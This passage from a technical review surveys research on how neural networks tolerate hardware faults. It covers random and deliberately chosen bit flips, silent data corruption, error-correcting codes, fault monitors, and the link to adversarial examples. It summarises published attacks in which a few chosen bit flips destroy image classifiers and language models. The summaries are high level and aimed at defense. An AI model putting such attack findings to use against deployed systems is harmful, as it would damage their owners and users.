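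In a digit-recognition network with about 62,600 weights, 49% of the weights were vulnerable to bit flips when stored in floating point, but none were when stored as 8-bit integers.

### Random flips and chosen flips

That test covered only one flip at a time. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compared random flips with flips that a search algorithm chose with full knowledge of the weights. Their main example was ResNet-18, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes:

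| Format of the weights | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1, in the highest exponent bit of a random weight | Network stops working |
| 8-bit integer | 100 random | Accuracy falls by less than 1 percentage point |
| 8-bit integer | 13 chosen | Accuracy falls from about 70% to 0.1% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an accuracy of 0.1%. The network's weights fill 93 million bits, so there are about $10^{94}$ ways to choose 13 of them. The search checks only a tiny fraction of these combinations, so fewer than 13 flips might be enough.

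The larger ResNet-50 stores more than twice as many bits but was no safer, since 11 chosen flips ruined it. In smaller networks of the same type, the researchers found no clear relation between the number of flips needed and whether the weights had 4, 6 or 8 bits. This fits the calculation that range matters more than precision. They also trained a network against its own worst flips, but this did not protect it, probably because there were too many other bits to flip.

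As in AlexNet, the damage depended on the layer's position. In a ten-class version of VGG16, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to chance, while the same number in the last layer left it at 84.6%.

Ordinary radiation is extremely unlikely to hit such a combination, so the result matters mainly for security. Attackers can flip bits in memory on purpose, and they need little precision when the weights are floating-point. Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker with no control over where the flips landed, using measurements from 12 sets of memory chips. On average, VGG16 lost more than a tenth of its accuracy in 15.6 of 25 attempts. The program crashed in only 6 of the 300 attempts, so its owner would usually have had no obvious warning.

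### Single weights in large language models

A large language model can depend on a single weight out of billions. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. The model could no longer produce sensible text, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the critical one, lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points.

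This is almost the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from distributed representation. It also means that flips from 1 to 0, which were harmless in Hong's image classifiers, can ruin a language model, because such a flip in a high exponent bit could shrink the critical weight to almost zero. But a random flip would hit that weight only about once in seven billion times.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which fewer than ten bit flips, chosen by the attacker, caused the collapse of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights.

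### How often faults occur in practice

Silent data corruption also happens during training, when a wrong result can enter the weights and affect everything the network learns afterwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. Obvious processor and memory failures caused far more.

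This is about one case per processor every 400 years, or almost 300 per billion processor-hours. The true rate may be higher, because the count excludes corruption that nobody noticed. Even at the counted rate, cases are routine in a training run of this size.

Some of these errors come from faulty processor cores rather than stray particles. Hochschild and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, reported that Google found a few cores per several thousand machines that sometimes computed wrong results without warning. Such a core can keep making errors until someone identifies and removes it.

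Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) measured a network's accuracy given that a transient error has occurred, because a failure rate does not show how bad the failures are. An engineer needs both the failure rate and this accuracy, since a rare fault that ruins every answer may matter more than a common one that changes a few.

### Faults on physical chips

Simulations usually flip bits in weights or signals, but a fault in a real chip can also affect the circuits that control the calculation. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) applied short electromagnetic pulses to a small commercial accelerator running three image classifiers. Some pulses had no measurable effect, some lowered accuracy slightly, and some made the device hang until the researchers switched its power off and on.

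The worst outcome for a user was a lasting loss of accuracy without any error message. At the most sensitive spots on the chip, 18% to 31% of single pulses reduced accuracy to below 5% until the researchers reloaded the model. Pulses could do this even while the device was idle, so checking the weights only when they are loaded is not enough. Running the same input again would not help much either, because the fault persists. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly testing the device on an image whose correct answer is known.

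The percentages apply to deliberate pulses at carefully chosen spots. The researchers warn that these figures do not predict how often such devices fail in normal use.

Chips also become less reliable as they age, because their transistors switch more slowly and a result may not be ready in time. Designers normally allow for this by setting a slower clock speed, which reduces performance from the first day. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues simulated aging circuits in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They found that at a low supply voltage, aging could cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50% at a level of 20% on a scale where 100% is the worst case. Adding noise during training reduced the drop in accuracy, so the chip could keep a higher clock speed.

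### Limiting the size of an error

The simplest protection against exploding values is to cap the activations. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLUs with versions that never output more than 6. In a digit-recognition network trained this way, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 50% to 1.4% with no loss of accuracy.

Adding the same cap to AlexNet after training reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 47% to 2.8%, but accuracy without faults fell from 56.5% to 39.8%. A separate cap for each layer, set at the largest signal normally seen there, kept accuracy at 56.5% and still reduced the vulnerable share to 5.3%. For VGG16, per-layer caps left 12% of the weights vulnerable.

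Ma and Bloom point out that caps are less suitable for networks that predict a numerical value, because the size of the signal is part of the prediction.

A designer can instead check for abnormal values or harden the most sensitive parts of the chip. For selected networks and number formats, Li and colleagues' software detector caught 92% of the errors it was meant to find, and 98% of its alarms were genuine. They also proposed hardening only those storage cells that hold the most sensitive bits in the arithmetic circuits. This reduced the failure rate of those circuits about a hundredfold, with roughly 20% more area.

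Finding the sensitive bits may require testing. Ma and Bloom cite experiments on small quantized networks in which flipping a higher bit often did less damage than flipping a lower one, because later layers masked the larger error.

### Correcting and detecting flips

Error-correcting codes work very well if flips are rare and independent. The standard code, which corrects single flips, adds six check bits to a 16-bit weight. If one bit in a million flipped in VGG16, its weights would contain about 2,200 flipped bits, far more than the nine or so they can tolerate. The code would correct all of them unless some weight had two or more flips, and the chance of that is only about 3%. The code does much worse if one particle flips several neighboring bits, as in Ma and Bloom's simulations.

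Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, proposed setting a weight to zero when the error-correcting code detects two flips that it cannot correct. In a small digit network with one bit in ten flipped, this gave more than 300% higher accuracy than the code alone and took 47.5% more chip area. At that error rate, which is far higher than a working memory should produce, about two thirds of the stored weights would contain at least two flips. Zeroing a weight is sensible in a network that tolerates lost weights, but zeroing the critical weight in Llama-7B would ruin the model.

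Another approach monitors the network's behavior instead of its memory. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) trained a small second network to detect faults from the scores an image classifier gives to all its classes. In one example, a flipped bit made a classifier read a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the class "6" normally gets the lowest score, but here its score was among the highest. The second network detected the effects of single flips with over 90% accuracy. It does not correct them, so the system still has to reload the weights or repeat the calculation elsewhere.

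Rahaman and colleagues built a similar monitor into the accelerator. It tracks statistics such as the share of inactive units in each layer, and resets weights that look abnormal. Its detection accuracy reached 98% for image classifiers but ranged from 74% to 95% for language models. Resetting the weights restored nearly all of the image classifiers' accuracy but only part of the language models'. The monitor added less than 4% to the chip's area and about 10% to the time per answer.

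### Networks without numerical weights

Bacellar and colleagues studied networks that replace the weighted sum with a lookup table. A unit with $K$ binary inputs stores one output bit for each of the $2^K$ input combinations, so a unit that computes the AND of two inputs stores four bits. The unit reads only one stored bit for each input combination. If each stored bit has flipped with probability $p$, the unit's output is wrong with probability $p$, however many inputs it has. In contrast, a unit that computes a weighted sum with six 8-bit weights uses all 48 stored bits for every output.

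In a network of lookup tables, a wrong output can make units in the next layer read the wrong entry, so errors can grow with depth. But no flip can produce a huge value, and each unit passes its output to only a few others. On a set of standard tasks for small devices, the lookup networks remained stable at error rates where floating-point networks failed sharply. Bacellar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or a language model.

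## What the reviews conclude, 2003 to 2026

Most of the studies described so far tested a few networks against one or two kinds of fault. In the early 2000s researchers began trying to fit such results into a general picture, and Chandra and Singh (2003) proposed a framework in *Fault tolerance of feedforward artificial neural networks*. The old assumption that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant lasted a long time in this literature. Singh, Chandra and Rai (2009) repeated it at the start of *Fault Models for Neural Hardware*, then reported that networks trained with resilient backpropagation, a faster variant of the usual algorithm, were not inherently fault tolerant. Singh (2011), in *Fault Tolerance of Sigmoidal Feedforward Artificial Neural Networks*, more cautiously described graceful degradation as a claim based on the analogy with biology.

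### Real but limited tolerance

Chip components were becoming less reliable by the 2010s, which gave engineers a practical reason to return to fault tolerance. In *Fault and Error Tolerance in Neural Networks*, Torres-Huitzil and Girau (2017) reviewed the types of fault, the measures of tolerance and the passive techniques for improving it. They concluded that networks have some natural tolerance, but only a limited amount. Later researchers have used the review as a source on fault types, for example in *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, which works out when it is possible to learn a model that tolerates random or deliberately chosen faults.

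The two reviewers explained their judgement more fully in related papers, including *Fault Tolerance of Self Organizing Maps*. There, Torres-Huitzil, Popovych and Girau (2017) wrote that people believe neural networks have built-in tolerance because the units work in parallel and there are usually more of them than the task needs. They objected that a rough resemblance to the brain does not guarantee the brain's tolerance, especially in a small network. In their view, most networks cannot be called fault tolerant unless they are deliberately designed to be.

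They also pointed out that fault tolerance depends on what counts as failure. If a fault lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 91%, the network tolerates the fault when the application requires 90% and fails when it requires 93%. Like Phatak and Koren, they accepted measuring partial tolerance by testing a small random sample of the possible faults.

Girau and Torres-Huitzil (2018), in *Fault Tolerance of Self Organizing Maps*, extended this work and gave an example of how the stuck-at fault model misrepresents hardware. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose logic a designer sets by loading configuration bits into small lookup tables. If radiation flips one of these bits, the table gives a wrong answer only for the input combination that reads that bit, and the error lasts until someone reloads the configuration. A table that computes the AND of two bits would be wrong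 for one of its four input combinations. The stuck-at model cannot reproduce this. An output stuck at 1, for instance, would be wrong for three of the four.

Because most earlier work focused on feedforward networks, Girau and Torres-Huitzil ran experiments on self-organizing maps. Each unit in such a map stores a typical input pattern, and the unit whose pattern is closest to a new input responds to it. Neighboring units learn similar patterns, so a neighbor can often take over from a damaged unit. The maps degraded gracefully when the researchers flipped bits in them, and hardware design affected fault tolerance more than the training method did.

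In particular, the maps became more tolerant when the size of each weight's register matched the precision the weight needed, probably because a shorter register has fewer high-order bits for a fault to flip. A fault can turn a weight of 3 into 131 in an 8-bit register, but a 2-bit register can't hold a value above 3.

### The papers since 2019

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications*, by Cristiana Bolchini, Luca Cassano and Antonio Miele, surveyed papers published between January 2019 and March 2024 using a more formal method. The first search returned 2,163 results, many about using machine learning to diagnose faults in other equipment, such as power lines. After discarding irrelevant papers and following references to find others, the reviewers read 244 and judged 222 eligible (220 in the preprint). They reported on 85 of these, chosen for their general usefulness, and classified the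 76 that made new technical contributions.

The classification shows how far the subject has moved towards specific chips:

| Hardware studied | Papers |
|---|---|
| Graphics processors | 13 |
| FPGAs | 12 |
| Accelerators built for neural networks | 12 |
| General-purpose processors | 5 |
| No particular hardware | 34 |

Single event upsets, bit flips caused by radiation, are the most common fault model and appear in 44 of the 76 papers. Stuck-at faults appear in 18, three of which also study single event upsets. The other 17 papers corrupt values in the network without specifying a hardware fault as the cause. Most of the papers test image classifiers, especially those in the ResNet and VGG families.

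Bolchini and colleagues deliberately excluded several topics, including spiking networks, vision transformers and faults caused by manufacturing variations. Excluding manufacturing variations left out much of the research on weight noise. They started from two databases, and in one of them, Scopus, they also excluded papers filed under physics, mathematics, materials science or neuroscience. That probably removed many studies of analog devices and some of the proofs about failing units, although they may have recovered a few by following references. A few of the classified papers test language transformers, but the review does not analyze those models, so it is a poor guide to failures like that of Llama-7B, which losing one weight could ruin.

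### From the network to the chip

Bolchini and colleagues describe three main ways to measure the effect of a hardware fault. The easiest is to corrupt weights or signals in software. An engineer can do this as soon as the network is trained, without the chip, but the accuracy of the result depends on how well the assumed errors match those the chip would cause. Another is to inject faults into the hardware itself or expose it to radiation. This is more accurate, but it requires specialist skills and usually happens late in the design, when changes are expensive. Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues (2021) classified fault-injection methods similarly in *Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment*.

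The third way combines the other two, and the simulator CLASSES was developed to do this. Researchers first inject faults into the hardware while it runs a single operation of the network, such as a convolution, and record which patterns of wrong values appear in the output and how often. They then insert the same patterns into a software copy of the whole network and measure the effect on its answers. This captures errors that a test flipping one weight at a time would miss, because one fault in a graphics processor can corrupt many neighboring values at once.

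*Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022) also sorts protective methods by level, with those that change the network itself at the top. It warns that relying only on lower-level protection can add prohibitive overhead as networks grow. The top-level methods all exploit the network's own redundancy, so they depend on knowing which units are sensitive to faults.

Unlike Torres-Huitzil and Girau, the recent reviews assume some natural tolerance and examine how much hardware it can save. If only a tenth of a network's computation is critical, tripling that tenth adds 20% to the total work, compared with 200% for tripling everything. Protecting only the critical parts is safe only if the designer has found all of them, and random tests are bad at finding rare ones.

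Other reviews cover newer kinds of hardware. *Resiliency Approaches in Convolutional, Photonic, and Spiking Neural Networks* (Bosio, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) compares fault models and protective methods for convolutional networks with those for photonic networks, which compute with light, and spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses. Work on spiking chips has revived the idea of spreading information over many units. *Population coding to improve fault tolerance of neuromorphic networks in regression tasks* (Gleyo and Girau, 2026) studies this as a protection against dead or saturated units, partly so that manufacturers could use chips with some defects instead of discarding them. In this approach the designer adds the redundancy, whereas the argument from distributed representation was that training would produce it.

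### Older ideas in the recent reviews

Bolchini and colleagues list six earlier surveys in their introduction. The oldest dates from 2019, and Torres-Huitzil and Girau's is not among them. The period they chose also excludes all the experiments of the 1990s, yet several of the methods they describe closely resemble older ones:

| Method in the 2024 review | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|
| Injecting faults during training | Sequin and Clay's random disabling of units (1990) |
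| Limiting signals to their normal range | Clay and Sequin's limit on each unit's contribution (1991) |
| Removing unimportant units and tripling critical ones | Mehrotra and colleagues' algorithm for deleting and adding units (1994) |
| Testing a statistical sample of the possible faults | Phatak and Koren's random tests (1995) |
| Finding the errors a chip causes, then simulating them in the whole network | Piuri's design procedure (2001) |

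Bolchini and colleagues call the first of these a "novel hardening paradigm". The recent versions work on much larger networks and often use errors observed on real chips, but the review omits some older results that would still be useful. It discusses how many faults to inject during training, because too many can prevent the network from learning and too few may not protect it, but it does not mention Ho and colleagues' finding that training with weight noise can fail to minimize the error under that noise. Phatak and Koren's proof that two copies of a hidden layer can be too few also falls outside the period it covers. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* covers slightly more of the older work, including the use of weight decay.

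Bolchini and colleagues describe a method that, like Raji and colleagues', sets a faulty weight to zero, on the grounds that zeroing a single weight generally does not affect a deep network's result. Segee's most damaging weights were clear exceptions. Losing older results like this can also make the assumption look safer than it is.

### Why results are hard to compare

Even recent studies of the same question can disagree. Bolchini and colleagues report that Goldstein and colleagues (2020) found 16-bit integers more fault-tolerant than 32-bit floating-point numbers, but warned that using only 8 bits could reduce tolerance. Sabbagh and colleagues (2019) found that storing weights less precisely greatly increased tolerance, while pruning made no difference. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that heavily pruned networks coped better with errors in their weights. Bolchini and colleagues concluded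 that no rule holds for every network and that each safety-critical application needs its own analysis.

Some disagreements may arise because researchers count faults differently. A fault rate of 1% can mean that one weight in a hundred is wrong, or that one bit in a hundred has flipped. In the second case, about 8% of 8-bit weights and 28% of 32-bit weights contain at least one flipped bit.

The number format adds a further complication. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in deep learning, keeps all eight exponent bits of a 32-bit floating-point number and drops 16 of the fraction bits. Bolchini and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable to faults. Whether a test shows this depends on how it sets the number of flips. For a network with a million weights, the expected number of flips in the highest exponent bit, which does the most damage, is:

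| Test | 32-bit floating point | Bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 flips in total | about 3 | about 6 |
| One flip per million bits | 1 | 1 |

Bfloat16 looks twice as vulnerable in the first test, but the second shows no difference. The second test is usually fairer for radiation, because a memory with half as many bits gets about half as many flips.

Researchers also measure the damage in different ways. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and a fault then changes ten of its answers. Six go from right to wrong, one goes from wrong to right, and three go from one wrong label to another. Accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, but 10% of the answers differ from those of the fault-free network. A tool that Alberto Bosio and colleagues built in 2019 instead checks whether the score of the top-ranked class has moved by more than 5%, so a fault can count as unsafe even if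 no label changes. Other studies report failures over time, which depend on how often the hardware develops faults as well as on what the faults do.

These differences would matter less if researchers tested competing methods side by side, but according to Bolchini and colleagues, they often compare a new protection only with an unprotected network. This shows whether the protection helps, but not whether it is better than the alternatives. The tests are also difficult to repeat. Only 14 of the 76 classified papers came with publicly available software, and the reviewers considered 21 reproducible, either because the software was available or because the description was detailed enough. Of the 32 papers mainly about protection, only two came with software, and the reviewers judged six reproducible, the worst record of any group. Custom-built test networks add to the difficulty because other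 researchers may be unable to reconstruct them.

The reviewers recommend that everyone report at least one common measure, and they propose a shared set of benchmarks covering different chips and applications. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks* had already proposed a general method for comparing networks in the 1990s, and found that fault tolerance depended on the training algorithm and the network's initial state. A fair benchmark would therefore have to include several copies of each network, trained from different starting weights, because a single copy might be unusually tolerant or fragile.

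## Weight faults and adversarial examples, 2013 to 2026

The reviews concern damage inside the network, but another line of research changes only its input. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make image classifiers give confident wrong answers by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a simple way to make them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the network's answer worse. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

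$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell).$$

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind and resets any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the nearest value within that limit.

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. With $n$ training images $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, it looks for the weights that solve

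$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{|x_i'-x_i|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_w(x_i'),y_i).$$

Neti, Schneider and Young had used the same min-max form in 1992, with faults in place of altered inputs. The defense works only partly. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, used it to train a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network labeled 86% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 53% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range.

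### One sum, two ways to disturb it

A unit computes $w\cdot x$, the sum of the products $w_ix_i$. For one unit and one input, changing a weight by 1% has the same effect on this sum as changing the matching input component by 1%.

Small changes can affect a network far more when someone chooses them than when they are random. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs of +1 or −1 and weights of size 0.01. If the signs of the inputs and weights are unrelated, the weighted sum typically has a magnitude of about 1. Changing every input by 0.01 changes each product by 0.0001. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.01. If an attacker chooses the directions so that all the changes add up, the sum shifts by 1, which is enough to reverse the answer.

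For $n$ weights of equal size, the worst case is $\sqrt n$ times as large as the typical random case. The next table keeps the typical sum at 1 by giving each weight a size of $1/\sqrt n$, and changes every product by 1%:

| Number of weights | Typical shift, random changes | Shift, worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

The middle column matches a 1990 result by Stevenson, Winter and Widrow, who found that random weight errors do about the same damage however many weights a unit has. The last column shows why a network that tolerates such errors well can still be easy to fool. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard found a similar relation for whole classifiers in 2016. Where the boundary between two classes is nearly flat, random noise has to be about $\sqrt n$ times as large as adversarial noise to change the answer, where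 $n$ is now the number of inputs.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues cited adversarial examples as a reason to leave the worst case out of their guarantee for random crashes. They argued that bounds that allow for the worst case are too pessimistic for hardware, because hardware faults are mostly random.

If the weights differ in size, the ratio between the worst case and the random case is $\sum|w_i|$ divided by $\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which can be anywhere from 1 to $\sqrt n$. The earlier example of ten hidden units that each send a signal of 1 shows what follows from this:

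| Change in the output | Ten weights of 1 | One weight of 10, nine zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight lost | 1 | 10 |
| Random changes of 0.1 in every signal | about 0.3 | 1 |
| Worst-case changes of 0.1 in every signal | 1 | 1 |

Spreading the output over many weights protects against lost weights and random noise, but it does nothing against an attacker who can change every signal by a fixed amount. Avoiding contributions that cancel should help against both faults and attacks. If contributions of 5 and −4 produce an output of 1, an attacker who can change each by 10% shifts the output by 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a single contribution of 1. Losing the weight that contributes 5 shifts the output by 5.

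### Where the likeness ends

An attacker can change each image differently, while a faulty weight stays the same for all of them. Wu and colleagues describe the worst input change as local to one example and the worst weight change as global. A weight change that makes one answer worse may leave another unchanged or improve it.

This makes a single weight change weaker than the one-input calculation suggests. Suppose an attacker can change each of the 10,000 weights by 1% and wants to hurt 100 unrelated inputs. The best compromise is to push each weight in the direction that hurts most of the inputs. This shifts each sum by about 0.08 in the harmful direction, which is far less than the 1 possible for a single input but still eight times the typical random shift. Real images of the same class have much in common, so a weight change that hurts one will often hurt the others too.

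Weight faults can also be much larger than adversarial perturbations. An adversarial example has to look like the original image, and its pixel values are limited to a fixed range. A flipped exponent bit can multiply a weight by $2^{128}$, and training on small disturbances does not protect a network against a change that large.

Physical faults are also rarely chosen for the damage they do, since wear and radiation affect weights regardless of their importance to the network. The bit-flip attacks of the last decade are an exception, and in 1989 Carter and colleagues deliberately placed faults where they would be damaging.

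A defender knows the correct weights in advance and can use an error-correcting code to restore them if they change. Such a code cannot undo an adversarial change made to an image before it reaches the device, because the defender never had the original image.

### Searching for the worst weight change

Wu and colleagues changed the weights to make networks more robust to changes in the inputs. After 200 passes through the data, their adversarially trained network was right on 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. They noticed that as the gap between training and test accuracy grew, the loss on attacked images also became more sensitive to small changes in the weights.

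Their method therefore disturbs both the images and the weights. For each batch, the program makes adversarial images, then finds a small weight change $v$ that raises the loss on the whole batch. It computes the gradient with the disturbed weights $w+v$, takes a training step and removes $v$. This closely resembles training with weight noise, except that the program chooses the noise to raise the loss. The method added about 8% to the training time.

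They limited the size of $v$ in each layer to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights. A fixed limit would make little sense, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the output of a ReLU network.

At the end of training, accuracy on attacked test images was 54.7%, compared with 44.4% for ordinary adversarial training. Much of this gain came from avoiding a decline in accuracy late in training. With each training run stopped at its best point, the gain is smaller, from 52.8% to 55.4%, and accuracy on unattacked images falls from 85.6% to 82.0%.

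Wu and colleagues also compared random and chosen weight changes. Random changes clearly raised the loss only when they were as large as the weights. Chosen changes raised it much more at 0.5% of that size, so they were more than 200 times as effective. The $\sqrt n$ rule would give a factor of over 3,000 for a network with about 11 million weights, but it applies only to small changes in a single sum, and these random changes were large and spread across a whole network.

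Training with random weight changes instead of chosen ones made almost no difference to accuracy on attacked images when the changes were up to 30% of the weights' size. Changes of 60% or more reduced that accuracy because the network could no longer learn the training images properly.

### Certificates against weight changes

A failed attack does not prove that no damaging change exists. Researchers had already developed certificates for inputs, which are calculations that prove no input change below a certain size can alter the network's answer. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng, Zhao and colleagues adapted one of these methods to weights.

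The method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For example, if a unit's sum $s$ stays between −1 and 3 for all allowed weight changes in an earlier layer, its output lies between $0.75s$ and $0.75(s+1)$. Replacing every ReLU with these lines gives a lower limit on the score of the correct class and an upper limit on the score of every other class. If the lower limit is above all the upper limits, no allowed weight change can alter the answer. The program repeats this with larger and smaller weight changes to find the largest size it can certify.

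Weng and colleagues compared their certificates with an attack that alters one layer's weights to make the network mislabel chosen images while keeping most other answers correct. For a ten-layer network that reads handwritten digits, the results were:

| Layer changed | Certified safe change in every weight | Largest weight change made by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
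| Eighth | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| Ninth | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| Tenth (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

For the last layer, the certificate is within a factor of nine of the change used in the attack, but for the seventh layer it is 21,000 times smaller. The limits get looser with each layer the calculation passes through, as in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound for failed neurons. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also take the smaller certificates for earlier layers as a sign that those layers are more vulnerable. The attack results support that only weakly, since the change used in the seventh layer was a little over half the size of the one in the last layer.

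A certificate of this kind suits weight noise because it allows all the weights in the layer to change at once. It does not cover the loss of a single weight of 0.1 in the last layer, which is a far larger change than 0.0083. The main practical use the researchers found was in rounding weights. Using the certified sizes to limit how far rounding could move each weight improved test accuracy by around 10% in an eight-layer network for reading house numbers.

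### Training against random and chosen bit flips

In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) applied methods from adversarial training to actual hardware faults. They wanted to run accelerators at a lower voltage, which saves energy but flips bits in the memory that holds the weights, and to protect against attackers who flip bits on purpose.

Part of their solution is a hard limit on the size of every weight during training. Training rewards confident answers, and a network with small weights can only be confident by using many of them, so the limit pushes it from something like one weight of 10 towards ten weights of 1. Smaller weights alone would not help, because the errors from bit flips shrink in proportion to the weights.

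They then trained with random bit flips, averaging the gradients from the intact and the damaged network at each step. In another version, they chose the flips with a search modeled on projected gradient descent. The next table gives each network's error rate on CIFAR-10 test images after the most damaging attack they found, compared with 90% for random guessing.

| Training, with 8-bit weights | No flips | 160 chosen flips | 320 chosen flips | 640 chosen flips |
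|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight limit | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Weight limit | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Weight limit and random flips | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% |
| Weight limit and chosen flips | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% |

In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan found that training against chosen flips was useless. Here it helped, but on these images it didn't help much more than training with random flips.

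Stutz and colleagues were surprised that random flips helped so much, because training on random input noise generally gives little protection against adversarial examples. They attribute the result to the number of flips. Their network had about 5.5 million weights, and they flipped 2% of all bits during training, or about 880,000 at a time, of which 110,000 were the highest bit of a weight. By the $\sqrt n$ rule, 110,000 random flips of the highest bit in a single sum with equally important weights typically add up to about 330 times the effect of one flip. This is about as much as 320 chosen flips that all push the same way, and the protection had largely gone at 640. A real network is not a single sum, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows how training with enough random damage can substitute for training with a small amount of chosen damage. The same method does not work for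 images, because noise strong enough to match an adversarial change would hide the picture.

Small design choices also had large effects. With 4-bit weights and one bit in 2,000 flipped, a network that rounded its weights to the nearest allowed value misclassified 5.8% of images, while one that cut off the remainder misclassified 90%. Without flips, both misclassified 5% to 6%. Under an older attack with 160 flips, a network with a weight limit had an error of 15% when it used group normalization to rescale signals between layers, and 89% when it used batch normalization.

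Stutz and colleagues also flipped bits in the stored images, as a low-voltage chip would. Training with weight flips made networks more tolerant of flips in the signals between layers but had no effect on their tolerance of flips in the images. Training with flips in the weights, signals and images together raised the error without any faults from 4.6% to 9.2%. The image flips were random, not adversarial, but training that doesn't help against random flips probably wouldn't help much against adversarial examples.

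### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked inputs and weights together. For one unit, the combined effect is

$$(w+\Delta w)\cdot(x+\Delta x)-w\cdot x=\Delta w\cdot x+w\cdot\Delta x+\Delta w\cdot\Delta x.$$

The total size of the incoming signals limits the first term, and the total size of the weights limits the second, so one term can stay small in a network while the other grows. In the unit with 10,000 inputs, each of these two terms can reach 1 if every weight and signal changes by 1%, and the last term adds at most 0.01.

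The experiments used small four-layer networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training made a network more robust to input changes but less robust to chosen weight changes. Training against weight changes made networks only slightly more robust to input changes.

The trade-off was avoidable. Tsai and colleagues supplemented adversarial training with a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes, and their combined score for accuracy under both attacks rose by about 24% compared with adversarial training alone. They used a penalty because they thought min-max training against weight changes was not meaningful, since both the minimization and the maximization would act on the weights. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) more mildly calls such training "not straightforward".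 Neti and colleagues' formulation and Wu and colleagues' results both suggest that it makes sense if the allowed weight changes are properly limited.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested ordinary hardware faults instead of deliberately chosen weight changes. They trained copies of a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, some with additional adversarial training, and set increasing shares of the weights to zero at random. The adversarially trained networks began to fail at lower fault rates than the others, and the difference became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zeroed. At 40%, the adversarially trained networks' average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98% to 70%.

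That average comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Four networks at about 84% and one at 15% would give the same figures, so a single bad run could account for much of the drop. The standard error of the average is about 14 points. Dangarikar and Merkel say their results show the direction of the effect, not its precise size. They tested one small network on an easy task, and only with weights stuck at zero.

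The comparison also did not control for training length. The ordinary networks trained for ten passes through the data, and the adversarially trained ones for five more. This matters because Segee had concluded that training tends to reduce fault tolerance. An ordinary network trained for fifteen passes would have shown how much of the difference was due to the adversarial images.

Still, the result agrees with that of Tsai and colleagues, who used a different kind of network and deliberately chosen weight changes. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that adversarial training reduces small digit classifiers' tolerance to weight changes, but they are weak evidence about large networks.

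Other results seem to show the opposite. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compared many adversarially trained networks and found that those whose loss rose least under weight changes were the most robust to new adversarial examples. Weight decay and limits on weight size, which can improve fault tolerance, also improved adversarial robustness. Wu and colleagues likewise found that their better networks were less sensitive to random weight changes.

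These findings are compatible with the trade-off because they compare adversarially trained networks with one another, whereas Tsai and colleagues and Dangarikar and Merkel compare such networks with ordinary ones. Adversarial training could make networks more fragile overall even if the less fragile adversarially trained networks are the better ones. The measurements also differ. The studies of flatness record the loss on attacked images after fairly small weight changes, while Dangarikar and Merkel recorded accuracy on ordinary images after deleting up to 80% of the weights.

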